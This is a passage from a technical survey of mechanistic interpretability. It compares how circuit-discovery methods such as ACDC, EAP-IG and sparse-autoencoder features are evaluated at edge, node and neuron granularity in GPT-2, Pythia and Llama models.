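| Docstring | KL | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| Greater-Than | KL | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.642 |
| IOI | KL | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |
| Docstring | Task | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.889 |
| Greater-Than | Task | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 | 0.766 | 0.811 | 0.631 |
| IOI | Task | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.728 |
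| X-Proportion | Task | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | 0.750 | 0.818 | 0.909 |
| Reverse | Task | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | 0.312 | 0.375 | 0.750 |

Conmy and colleagues describe the results for nodes as broadly similar to those for edges. In the three rows with KL divergence, the methods do rank the same at both levels, with ACDC first, subnetwork probing second and head importance scoring third. With the tasks' own measures, however, the ranking for nodes differs from the ranking for edges on all five tasks. On IOI, head importance scoring is the best of the three at finding edges and the worst at finding nodes.

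When the test is about nodes rather than edges, both node methods do relatively better on X-Proportion, where head importance scoring goes from a tie with ACDC to a clear lead. On IOI, they do relatively worse. This doesn't fit the idea that converting node scores to edges is simply a handicap, because then they should do relatively better on both tasks.

Part of the explanation could be that the "known" edge circuits are also partly the result of a conversion. The original IOI paper grouped the circuit's heads by function and drew connections between the groups. Conmy and colleagues converted this to edges by joining each member of one group to each member of the next, and they added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. The result has 1,041 edges, and the original paper had not tested each one separately. They built the 262-edge reference circuit for Greater-Than in a similar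 way, but left out some early connections from the original circuit because these would have made up more than half of its edges.

A reference like this contains whole blocks of edges, much like a circuit produced by the both-ends rule. If anything, it favours a converted node method, and it penalizes an edge method for leaving out connections within a block even when the model doesn't use them. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their references probably include extraneous edges and miss some important ones, and that this limits the conclusions the scores support.

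When drawing the curves, they assumed the worst case between the points that a method reached. A method that jumps from a very small circuit to a very large one therefore loses area even if its ranking is sensible, so an area below 0.5 doesn't have to mean that the method ranks the wrong edges higher. Converted node circuits are prone to such jumps because each new node brings in a batch of edges. In the Tracr models, whose reference circuits have only 10 and 15 edges, a single jump can change the area a lot.

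### When the correct circuit changes

The poor scores on the Tracr tasks are surprising, because the correct circuit should be known exactly for a compiled model. With zero ablation, ACDC did recover both circuits perfectly, with an area of 1.000 on each. With counterfactual ablation it got 0.679 and 0.200. (The statement by Conmy and colleagues that ACDC beats both other methods on Reverse holds only for zero ablation.)

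Miller and colleagues traced the problem to the reference circuits, which Conmy and colleagues had defined as the edges the models need under zero ablation. In X-Proportion, these include the purely positional edge from the input to the second layer's attention head. This edge isn't needed under counterfactual ablation, but a method that uses counterfactual ablation and leaves it out is still marked wrong against the reference.

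In 2024 Miller and colleagues ran the edge-scoring versions of all three methods on both Tracr models and compared the results with two references: the original circuits, and versions containing only the edges needed under counterfactual ablation. None of the methods fully matched the original reference, but all three recovered the counterfactual one perfectly. The circuits they found were the same in both comparisons, and only the list of "true" edges differed. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define an optimal circuit unless the ablation is also specified, and that overlap with a "ground truth" is misleading when researchers found that ground truth with a different ablation.

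Their explanation may not account for all the low scores of 2023. Conmy and colleagues had noticed that edges carrying only positional information would be missed, and they report scrambling the positions in their altered inputs so that these edges would matter. The scores for counterfactual ablation were still low.

Miller and colleagues also compared edge-scoring and node-scoring versions of all three methods, including a version of ACDC that ablates nodes, on the two Tracr models with the counterfactual reference. The edge versions were perfect, so the node versions could at best tie with them. Neither conversion rule allows a tie in X-Proportion, where one can check every edge and see the problem their objection describes. The attention head has to read information about the characters from the MLP before it, so any correct circuit contains the input, the MLP and the head. Once all three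 are included, the both-ends rule also adds the unnecessary edge from the input to the head. The outgoing-edge rule adds that edge sooner, together with the necessary edge from the input to the MLP.

The perfect scores don't show which of the three edge methods is best, and a model with one head per layer is much simpler than GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues later used a somewhat larger model, a transformer with six layers of four heads that they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Node attribution patching had an area of 0.30 when ranking the model's edges, against 0.73 for the edge version. With integrated gradients, the node version had 0.62, and two edge versions had 0.71 and 0.81. A random ranking had 0.44. The node methods therefore ranked edges less accurately than their edge counterparts, as the objection predicts, though this is a single model.

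Edge methods have not reached perfect scores on models of this kind either. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* trains a neural network on the graphs of several models with known circuits, then uses it to score the edges of models left out of training. On 16 test cases from InterpBench, a collection of such models, its best configuration had a median area of 0.902, close to the published median of 0.910 for EAP-IG.

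## What happens when a circuit is tested at a different granularity from the one at which it was found?

A node circuit behaves the same in a test whichever rule converts it into edges, but an edge circuit can behave differently when researchers test it as a set of nodes. They do this fairly often. Of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues surveyed, four tested their circuits by ablating nodes. Two of those four, on IOI and Docstring, had specified their circuits as edges.

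### Two tests of the same edges

Bayat Makou and colleagues define two ways to test an edge circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges live and replaces the signal on every other edge with its source's stored output on the altered input. Source-level evaluation keeps all of a node's outgoing edges live if at least one of them is selected.

Let C be the set of selected edges, and S the set of nodes where at least one of them starts. Let aᵤ be the output of node u during the test and a′ᵤ its stored output. Each component v then receives one term from every earlier node u:

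edge level: aᵤ if the edge from u to v is in C, otherwise a′ᵤ

source level: aᵤ if u is in S, otherwise a′ᵤ

The second line depends on C only through S, so source-level evaluation amounts to the ordinary node-level test of S.

A small example graph has an input, three heads (A, B and D) and an output. Each component passes on the sum of what it receives. The input sends 1 for the original sentence and 0 for the altered one, so every stored output is 0. In this example, a discovery method selects the chain from the input through A and B to the output. The table shows what each edge carries.

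| Edge | Selected | Full model | Edge level | Source level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A to B | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B to output | Yes | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Input to B | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A to output | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input to D | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D to output | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total at the output | | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The circuit recovers 25% of the full model's score at edge level and 75% at source level. The extra 50 points come from two edges that the method did not select, from the input to B and from A to the output. (The edge from the input to D is live too, but it is a dead end, because D is not a source.)

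In a real model, the same circuit can have a faithfulness of 0 at one granularity and 1 at another. GPT-2 small has 157 edges into its final output, one from each node. A circuit of just those edges contains 0.5% of the graph's edges and would be useless for IOI. At edge level, its faithfulness is 0 because no head or MLP receives anything from the original sentence, and the last word is the same in both sentences. At source level, its faithfulness is 1 because every node is the source of a selected edge, so nothing is ablated.

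Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend treating source-level results as an upper bound, but this is right only if the unselected edges raise the score overall. Suppose that the output subtracts twice what A sends along its direct edge. The full model now scores −2 + 2 + 1 = 1. The chain still scores 1 at edge level, which is 100% of the full model's score, but at source level it scores −2 + 2 = 0.

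### The IOI circuit, tested as edges

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by patching one connection at a time with activations from another sentence, and they specified it as edges between heads at particular token positions. To measure its overall faithfulness, they instead ablated nodes by replacing their activations with averages, and got 87%.

Miller and colleagues repeated the test and varied three of its choices. The scores rose substantially when they ablated edges instead of nodes. With edge ablation at the specified positions, which they consider the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, the median was well above 100%. This is a median over prompts, whereas the 87% is a ratio of two averages, so part of the gap may come from how the two figures were calculated. But edge-level scores were also higher than node-level scores within the new experiment, where both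 were calculated the same way.

Counterfactual ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. Scores were also consistently lower when the test treated each component the same way at every token position.

Node ablation gave lower scores than edge ablation, even though it leaves more of the model intact. Ignoring positions also leaves more intact, because each of the circuit's heads is then not ablated at any position. The extra connections and positions must on balance have reduced the logit difference, just as A's direct edge does in the modified example.

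Heimersheim and Janiak also specified edges and positions for the Docstring circuit, but they tested nodes at all positions, with counterfactual ablation. When Miller and colleagues retested the circuit with its heads active only at the specified positions, it did poorly, which suggests that much of its computation happens at other positions. Its edge-level score was much better when ablated activations were replaced with averages than with counterfactual activations. Miller and colleagues think that Heimersheim and Janiak would have trusted their circuit less after an edge-level counterfactual test, and perhaps more after an edge-level test with averages.

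Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) give exact figures for both tasks in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They tested the two handmade circuits and several automatically discovered ones, using the version of faithfulness that subtracts the empty circuit's score. The last column gives the share of the model's mistakes that each circuit also makes under mean ablation.

| Task and circuit | Size | Faithfulness, mean | Faithfulness, counterfactual | Mistakes reproduced, mean |
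|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, handmade | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 15.2% |
| IOI, ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 11.8% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 41.7% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 11.4% |
| Docstring, handmade | 8 heads | 1.017 | 0.765 | 35.8% |
| Docstring, ACDC, lenient | 129 edges | 0.729 | 0.918 | 53.3% |
| Docstring, ACDC, strict | 52 edges | 0.990 | 0.866 | 37.2% |
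| Docstring, EAP-IG | 500 edges | 0.651 | 0.842 | 69.4% |

Mean ablation gives the higher score for all four circuits on IOI but for only two of the four on Docstring. Which ablation gives the higher score therefore can't depend only on the ablations themselves.

For the handmade IOI circuit, Zhang and colleagues got 96% with mean ablation, while Wang and colleagues got 87% for the same heads. One possible reason is the number of sentences used to compute the averages. Miller and colleagues found that the score rises steadily as this number grows, and Wang and colleagues used only about seven sentences per template.

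### Why a score above 100% is not better

A circuit that recovers 130% of the full model's performance is as far from the model's behaviour as one that recovers 70%. It usually leaves out components that lower the model's performance, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that reduce the logit of the correct name.

GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on 884 of the 100,000 IOI test prompts that Zhang and colleagues generated. The ACDC circuit, at 117%, and the Edge Pruning circuits, at 149%, agree with the model on 97% to 98% of the prompts it gets right, but they reproduce only about an eighth of its mistakes (last column of the table). They choose the correct name on the rest of the prompts it gets wrong, so they don't correctly describe what GPT-2 small does on those prompts.

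A circuit can also score near 100% and still reproduce few of the mistakes. The handmade circuit reproduces only 15% of them under mean ablation, and the Edge Pruning circuit reproduces 18% under counterfactual ablation despite scoring almost exactly 100%. The EAP-IG circuit does best on IOI, but it is many times larger than the other edge circuits.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for parts missing from the handmade circuit by adding heads at further token positions, 63 head-position combinations in all. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on the prompts the model gets right fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41% of the mistakes. Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence, such as the bone in "gave a bone to". This information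 changes the signal that normally stops the name movers from copying the repeated name. An IOI circuit without these heads looks better at the task because it lacks one of the model's sources of error.

Averaging can hide further mismatches. In the modified example, the chain scores 100% at edge level only because the contributions it omits (+1, +1 and −2) cancel out. Mismatches can also cancel out across prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

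Such outliers are likely when the full model's logits for the two names are nearly equal, because the score's denominator is then close to zero. They also make the result depend on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 89%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues report that averaging the percentages gives substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit.

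### The edges that 75 circuits share

Leaving unselected edges live had the opposite effect for Pythia models on a copying task from the one it had on IOI. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and added a control condition that mixes words in their natural proportions. The model has to continue a repeated sequence of words. The altered prompt replaces the repeated words with other random words from the same band, which removes the repetition.

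Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times for each of five conditions in each of the five models, with fresh prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits. A model's universal core is the set of edges that appear in the circuits of all five conditions. The table gives the accuracy of the whole circuits and of the core at edge level. The core's accuracy is the whole circuits' accuracy minus the gap they report.

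| Model | Whole circuits | Universal core |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 | 0.12 |

At source level, the same cores have accuracies between 0.51 and 0.99. The gain over edge level is smallest in Pythia-70M (0.22) and largest in Pythia-1.4B (0.85), where the core's accuracy rises from 0.12 to about 0.97. That is higher than the edge-level accuracy of the whole circuits the core comes from, even though the core has only some of their edges.

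One reason for the larger gain may be that each selection keeps more edges live. In Pythia-1.4B, a head in the first layer has 392 outgoing edges, so selecting one keeps 391 others, compared with 45 others in Pythia-70M. But Pythia-70M also has less room to gain. Even with nothing ablated, it gets only 30% to 67% of the prompts right, depending on the band, while the four larger models get at least 93%. Five models are too few to separate these explanations.

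Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the result as an inflation of circuit accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. That figure applies to the core, which no discovery method proposed as a circuit. The whole circuits of the four larger models have accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96 at edge level, so source-level evaluation could raise them by at most 0.12 on average. The risk of inflated accuracy is greatest for an incomplete circuit, because source-level evaluation adds edges that the circuit is missing.

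### What a source-level score can hide

Two circuits with the same source nodes get the same source-level score, whatever their edges. In the original small example, the chain runs from the input through A and then B. A second circuit could use the two heads in parallel, each reading the input and writing to the output. The parallel circuit scores 50% at edge level and the chain 25%, but both score 75% at source level. A source-level test therefore can't show whether B depends on A, which researchers often want a circuit to explain.

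The same limitation applies to comparisons between the frequency bands. Circuits from different bands have quite different edges. In Pythia-1.4B, two of them typically share only 37% of the edges in either one. Some connections therefore seem to specialize in rare words and others in common ones. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges found in only one condition to the universal core, then tested the resulting circuit on every condition.

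In Pythia-1.4B, these edges raised accuracy by 0.76 on the condition they came from and by 0.73 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by only 0.01. The "specific" edges therefore help all bands almost equally, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call phantom specialization. A source-level test could hardly have detected this effect, because the core alone gets about 97% of prompts right at that level, leaving almost no room for more edges to improve accuracy.

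Edge-level tests can also find specialization where it exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that requires copying from the prompt and another that requires recalling a memorized answer. They first confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different groups of components for the two rules. The edges specific to one rule then gave no benefit on the other. This is a fairly easy case because the two rules rely on different components, so a source-level test might also have detected the difference. Differences in how the same components connect are harder to detect.

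The evidence for inflation comes from only one model family, one discovery method and one artificial task. A replication on subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are") confirmed that circuits with different edges can be interchangeable, but it didn't repeat the source-level evaluation. A check with EAP-IG tested specialization rather than inflation. The core's accuracy also depends on the ablation method. It collapses at edge level in the three largest models when activations are replaced with averages instead of counterfactual activations.

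### No fixed correction between the levels

The two studies disagree on whether node-level scores are higher or lower than edge-level scores, so subtracting a typical amount from a node-level score would not reliably convert it into an edge-level one.

| | Miller and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Handmade IOI circuit | Edges shared by ACDC circuits |
| Model | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
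| Ablation | Mean and counterfactual | Counterfactual |
| Measure | Logit difference recovered | Accuracy |
| Token positions | Separate or combined | Combined |
| Higher score | Edge level | Source level |

The difference in measures alone could explain some of the disagreement. Logit difference has no upper limit, so an edge test that removes harmful connections can raise it above the full model's. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, and it changes only when the model's first choice changes. The circuits also omit different kinds of connections. The universal core lacks connections that the task needs, some of which source-level evaluation restores, while the IOI circuit seems to leave out connections that work against the correct answer.

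Changing only the ablation method can affect similar circuits very differently. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a study of circuits in newer language models, uses counterfactual ablation but also tests its circuits under mean ablation. With mean ablation, the accuracy of its Docstring circuits falls to 0.00 in one Gemma model and one Llama model, but is still 0.92 in a smaller Llama model. Scores at two granularities are therefore comparable only if researchers run both tests on the same circuit, with the same ablation and measure.

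### Which test fits which claim

Miller and colleagues propose that researchers who specify a circuit as edges should test it by ablating edges, and that if they specify token positions, the test should take those positions into account. For the other choices, such as the ablation value, they think there is often no clearly correct answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend edge-level evaluation as the main measure.

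Presenting a list of edges as a circuit amounts to claiming that those connections are enough for the task. A source-level test also leaves the source nodes' other connections active, so a good result shows only that the source nodes are enough when they keep all their connections. A bad result doesn't refute the original claim either, because the extra connections may have caused it.

Sometimes, however, researchers want to make only the weaker claim. One of the circuits that Miller and colleagues retested concerns how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. With counterfactual ablation, the circuit never gave the correct sport. Miller and colleagues don't count this against the original study, which set out to find where in the model the recall happens, not to describe a complete circuit.

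*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for circuits that contain only a small fraction of the model's nodes, and tests them by replacing the nodes outside the circuit with their averages. A node-level test fits here because the claim is about how few nodes the task needs. Node-level tests are also easier to implement and need less computation than edge-level ones.

Edges that change between runs are another argument for coarser claims. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times on the same band in Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's prompts. If many sets of edges work equally well, it is hard to defend any one of them as the explanation, even after it passes an edge-level test. A claim about components may be more stable, but showing this would take repeated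 runs at the component level.

A circuit described at a coarser granularity may no longer distinguish between tasks. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares circuits for different tasks in Gemma-3-12B and finds much more overlap in nodes than in edges. It interprets this as the same components serving several tasks through partly different connections. The gap in overlap is weak evidence by itself, because two circuits that share an edge must also share the nodes at both ends, but they can share those nodes without sharing the edge. If the interpretation is right, though, a node-level test would miss much of what separates these tasks.

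Reporting both an edge-level and a source-node-level score for an edge circuit takes little extra work, because the list of edges determines the source nodes. If the two scores are close, the selected edges account for about as much of the behaviour as their source nodes do with every connection intact. If the source-node score is much higher, the circuit may include useful components but too few of the connections between them.

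## Can circuits made of neurons or learned features be compared with circuits made of heads?

In the circuits compared so far, each selected head, MLP or edge carries the whole vector that its source writes to the residual stream. Other methods select individual numbers from that vector, or features that a second network has extracted from it. Researchers can run the same behavioural test on all of these circuits, but comparing their sizes is harder because it requires deciding how many neurons or features count as one head.

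### MIB's weighted edge count

For neurons, Mueller and colleagues use a fraction. They define the size of a circuit C as

|C| = Σ |N(u) ∩ N(C)| / |N(u)|, summed over all edges (u, v) in C

Here N(u) is the set of dimensions in the output of node u, and N(C) is the set of dimensions that the circuit keeps across all nodes. The numerator is the number of u's dimensions that the circuit keeps, and the denominator is u's total number of dimensions. Each edge therefore counts as the fraction of its source node's dimensions that the circuit keeps, whatever its destination v. Dividing the sum by the number of edges in the graph gives the circuit's size as a percentage.

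In MIB's broad sense of the word, a head in GPT-2 small has 768 neurons, one for each number it writes to the residual stream. If the head is in layer 0, it has 409 outgoing edges. A circuit that keeps 77 of its 768 dimensions then has a size of

409 · 77/768 ≈ 41 edges

An edge circuit that keeps 41 of the head's connections whole would also have a size of 41, because every fraction is 1 when a circuit doesn't split its sources.

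The fraction allows node methods to produce very small circuits. MIB's lowest size limit for GPT-2 small is 32 edges, which is too few for this whole head but enough for 61 of its dimensions if the circuit contains nothing else. At that size, a "node circuit" can include early components only in part.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a community competition built on MIB, uses the same formula and the same definition of a neuron. But the submitted methods score edges or whole paths, so the competition did little to test the fraction itself.

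### What the fraction assumes

The formula counts every dimension of a given head equally, but in practice some dimensions matter far more than others. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* plots the estimated effects of single dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B, and the distributions have long tails. This isn't a decisive objection to the formula, because a measure of size doesn't have to measure importance, and edge counts also treat all edges equally. But it does mean that a neuron method can include only the most useful tenth of a head's dimensions and count them as a tenth of the head, while an edge method has to include each connection whole.

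The formula also counts a connection that carries a tenth of a vector's dimensions as a tenth of a connection. It therefore treats a circuit that keeps 77 dimensions on all 409 outgoing edges as equivalent to one with 41 full connections, although the two circuits are different. A neuron circuit can't send different dimensions to different destinations.

A tenth of the vector also need not have a tenth of the effect. Suppose a later component adds up two of the head's dimensions, and that from the altered sentence to the original, the first rises by 3 and the second falls by 2. The full connection changes the sum by 1. If the connection carries only the first dimension's change, the sum rises by 3, so one of the two dimensions has 300% of the full effect. If it carries only the second's, the effect is −200%.

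The dimensions of a head's output aren't independent either. Each head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers, which a fixed matrix maps to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Any 64 of those dimensions usually determine the other 704. So the 77 kept dimensions probably contain all of the head's information, even though they count as only a tenth of the head. They could also have almost any effect on later components.

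### One direction in two bases

Counting dimensions also assumes the axes are meaningful. Suppose a component outputs (3, 4) on the original sentence and (0, 0) on the altered one. The next component multiplies the first number by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adds the results, which gives 5 for the original sentence.

Now rotate the axes so that the first one points along the output. The output becomes (5, 0), the next component's weights become (1, 0), and the result is still 5. The model computes exactly the same thing, but a circuit that keeps only some of the dimensions doesn't:

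| Dimensions kept | Signal received, original axes | Signal received, rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 36% | 100% |
| Second only | 64% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Passing on the full signal takes two units with the original axes and one with the rotated axes. If the component has 409 outgoing edges, its weighted edge count is 409 with the original axes and 204.5 with the rotated ones. The gap grows with the number of dimensions. A direction spread over all 768 dimensions of a head in layer 0 counts as 409 edges, but as only about half an edge after a suitable rotation.

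One could rotate the whole residual stream of a Llama model, adjust the weights to match, and get the same output for every input. This works because the model's normalization divides each vector by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change, and the scale factors that follow can become part of the next weight matrix. The model's smallest neuron circuits could still have different sizes after the rotation.

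The hidden units inside an MLP are different, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (3, −4) into (3, 0). If the axes are first rotated so that the same vector becomes (5, 0), the function leaves it unchanged. Rotating the axes therefore changes what the model computes, so the architecture determines which axes matter, and researchers call these axes a privileged basis. This gives some reason to treat each hidden unit as a single component. There is no comparable reason for a dimension of an MLP's output, and MIB's neurons are mostly dimensions of outputs.

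### Why learned features fit badly

Learned features are an attempt to find better axes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns an activation vector h into a list of features z, and a decoder, which turns the features back into an approximation ĥ. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, write this as

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

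where σ is a nonlinear function. (The subscripts are simplified.) Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping most features at or near zero on any one input.

There are many more features than dimensions, so MIB's fraction has no obvious denominator. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B that have 32,768 features for 4,096 dimensions, eight times as many. An SAE of the same relative width for the layer-0 head in GPT-2 small would have 6,144 features. If the denominator is the head's 768 dimensions, one feature counts as 0.53 edges, and keeping all the features counts as 3,272 edges, eight times as many as keeping the head.

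If the denominator is the number of features instead, one feature counts as 0.067 edges and the full set counts as the correct 409. But an SAE four times as wide would reduce each feature to 0.017 edges, although the head hasn't changed, so researchers could make a circuit look smaller by training a larger SAE.

A larger SAE might also need more features for the same job, because features tend to split into narrower ones as the SAE grows. That would offset the smaller share of the graph that each feature takes up. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, however, SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features gave circuits of similar size in Gemma 2 2B. If a circuit keeps the same number of features while the total quadruples, its share of the graph falls to a quarter of what it was.

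Then there is the reconstruction error, the part of h that ĥ misses. A circuit test has to do something with it:

- If the error always stays live, part of the signal gets through without being listed in the circuit, and even an empty circuit may do some of the task.
- If the test always ablates the error, a circuit with every feature still falls short of the full model.
- If the error is a node, the search can keep or drop it like a feature.

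The last option is the default for sparse feature circuits, which Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced in work published in 2025. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the search scores the error term along with the features and includes it as one node if its score passes the threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, an error term is a vector of 4,096 numbers, while a feature is a single number. A circuit with 199 features and one error term therefore has 200 nodes, even though the error term could be carrying much of the signal.

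SAEs also add trained parts to the graph that, unlike heads and hidden units, do not belong to the model. A connection between two features passes through one SAE's decoder, part of the model, and another SAE's encoder. Replacing the SAEs could therefore change the graph even if the model stayed the same.

The number of possible connections also becomes enormous. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each have more than a billion pairs of features between them, whereas a graph of components might have a single edge in the same place. Methods that learn a mask would need one parameter for every pair. Yin and colleagues also need one coefficient for every pair, but they avoid ablations and backward passes through the model by fitting a sparse linear regression that predicts later features from earlier ones. An edge in their circuits means that one feature helps to predict another. They describe the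 result as a map of which features depend on which, and they don't claim to measure each edge's causal effect. The number of these edges therefore isn't comparable with the number that ACDC keeps, even if both circuits used the same units.

Mueller and colleagues leave learned features out of MIB's circuit comparison to make the evaluation cleaner, but they acknowledge that splitting MLPs into sparse features first might lead to better circuits.

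### Two hundred neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* directly compares hidden units with learned features. Its main task is subject–verb agreement. For each of four kinds of sentence, it uses 300 pairs of original and altered sentences to find the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. The paper measures both faithfulness under mean ablation and completeness, which is how much of the behaviour survives when the circuit is ablated and the rest of the model is left intact. Ideally, completeness is 0.

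| Units compared in Llama 3.1 8B | Scoring method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden units and MLP outputs | Integrated gradients | Circuits of hidden units are about 100 times smaller |
| MLP hidden units and SAE features | Integrated gradients | Circuits of hidden units are somewhat larger |
| MLP hidden units and SAE features | RelP | The gap closes, with about 200 hidden units enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness |

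RelP, like attribution patching, multiplies the change in each unit by a gradient, but it holds the attention patterns, the normalization factors and part of the MLP's nonlinearity fixed when calculating that gradient. RelP takes one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in these experiments. On Gemma 2 2B and 9B, too, circuits of hidden units were far smaller than circuits of output dimensions and competitive with circuits of features.

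The hundredfold difference in the first row is what we would expect from the rotation example. An MLP's output is a linear function of its hidden units, so both circuits describe the same components doing the same task. Llama 3.1 8B even has more hidden units per layer (14,336) than output dimensions (4,096). The paper suggests that the privileged basis explains the difference. It also notes that earlier comparisons between neurons and features used MLP outputs as the neurons, which put neurons at a disadvantage.

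The comparison of hidden units with features is about as fair as it can be. Both use the same model, task, ablation and test, and in both a node is a single number (apart from the error terms). For SAEs trained on MLP outputs, the scores also have the same zero point. The MLP's output is a linear function of its hidden units, and also of the features and the error term together, so replacing either set with its averages gives the average output. The conclusion that hidden units are about as sparse as features therefore seems sound for this task, although subject–verb agreement is a simple one.

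How to compare the 200 neurons with a circuit of heads is much less clear. The neurons are all in MLPs, and this graph has no nodes for attention, so every head keeps running whatever the circuit contains. Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit by ablating heads while the MLPs kept running. Even for the same task and model, "200 neurons" and "26 heads" would be counts of different parts of the network.

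The 200 is also a count of neurons, and ranking edges for the same task gives a much larger circuit. When the paper ranks the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, the circuit needs about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness, whereas 200 neurons can have at most 19,900 connections between them.

### What 70% means in Llama-3.2-1B

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library that can search for circuits of whole components or of neurons. They used the same methods to find both kinds of circuit for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, and ran the same two tests on each. One test replaces activations with those from the altered sentence (patching), and the other replaces them with zeros.

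| Scoring method | Units | Units kept | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs | 371 of 528 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| EAP-IG | Neurons | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| EAP | Heads and MLPs | 371 of 528 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| EAP | Neurons | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 0.89 | −0.35 |

Seth and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG remains faithful at the finer granularity. The patching scores support this only weakly, because a circuit that keeps 70% of the model could easily score 1.00. With zero ablation, the neuron circuit recovers about a third less than the component circuit. This may be because dropping neurons damages the outputs of many components, whereas dropping whole components leaves the others complete. With simple EAP, the neuron circuit even scores the wrong name above the right one. All of these results come from one run on one model,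 so the size of the gap is uncertain.

These four scores are comparable because the tests are the same. The sizes look comparable too, since every circuit keeps 70% of its units. But 70% of the units is a different amount of the model in each case, and for neurons it also depends on what a neuron is. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP:

| What counts as a unit | Units per head | Units per MLP | Units in the model | Share in heads |
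|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole components | 1 | 1 | 528 | 97% |
| Output dimensions | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1,081,344 | 97% |
| Output dimensions of heads, hidden units of MLPs | 2,048 | 8,192 | 1,179,648 | 89% |
| Internal values of heads, hidden units of MLPs | 64 | 8,192 | 163,840 | 20% |

Seth and colleagues must have counted 2,048 neurons per head, because their total matches the third row, although they describe an attention neuron as a single channel of a head, which sounds like the last row. A head computes only 64 values before spreading them over the residual stream, so over a million of the "neurons" in this count come from 32,768 independent values.

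CircuitKIT can count MLP neurons as output dimensions, which is its default and matches MIB, or as hidden units, which Seth and colleagues chose for this experiment. In another experiment, they used a different discovery method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a slightly larger model, and reported a total of 43,008 neurons. That is 27 times fewer than in Llama-3.2-1B, and equals exactly 1,536 per layer, the width of the model's residual stream. A reader who saw only the two counts might think the second circuit came from a far smaller model.

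MIB's weighted edge count would put the circuits on one scale, but it wouldn't make them the same size. With the Q/K/V split and the whole input included, 371 of the 528 components have between 48% and 92% of the model's outgoing edges, depending on their layers. The neuron circuit's size would also depend on where its neurons are, so either circuit could be larger.

### Comparing behaviour without counting

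Researchers can sometimes compare units without measuring size. MIB's second track, which is separate from its circuit comparison, tests methods for finding where a model represents a variable, such as the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. One method learns which dimensions of a vector, or which SAE features, to select. The test then replaces the selected units with their values on another input and checks whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

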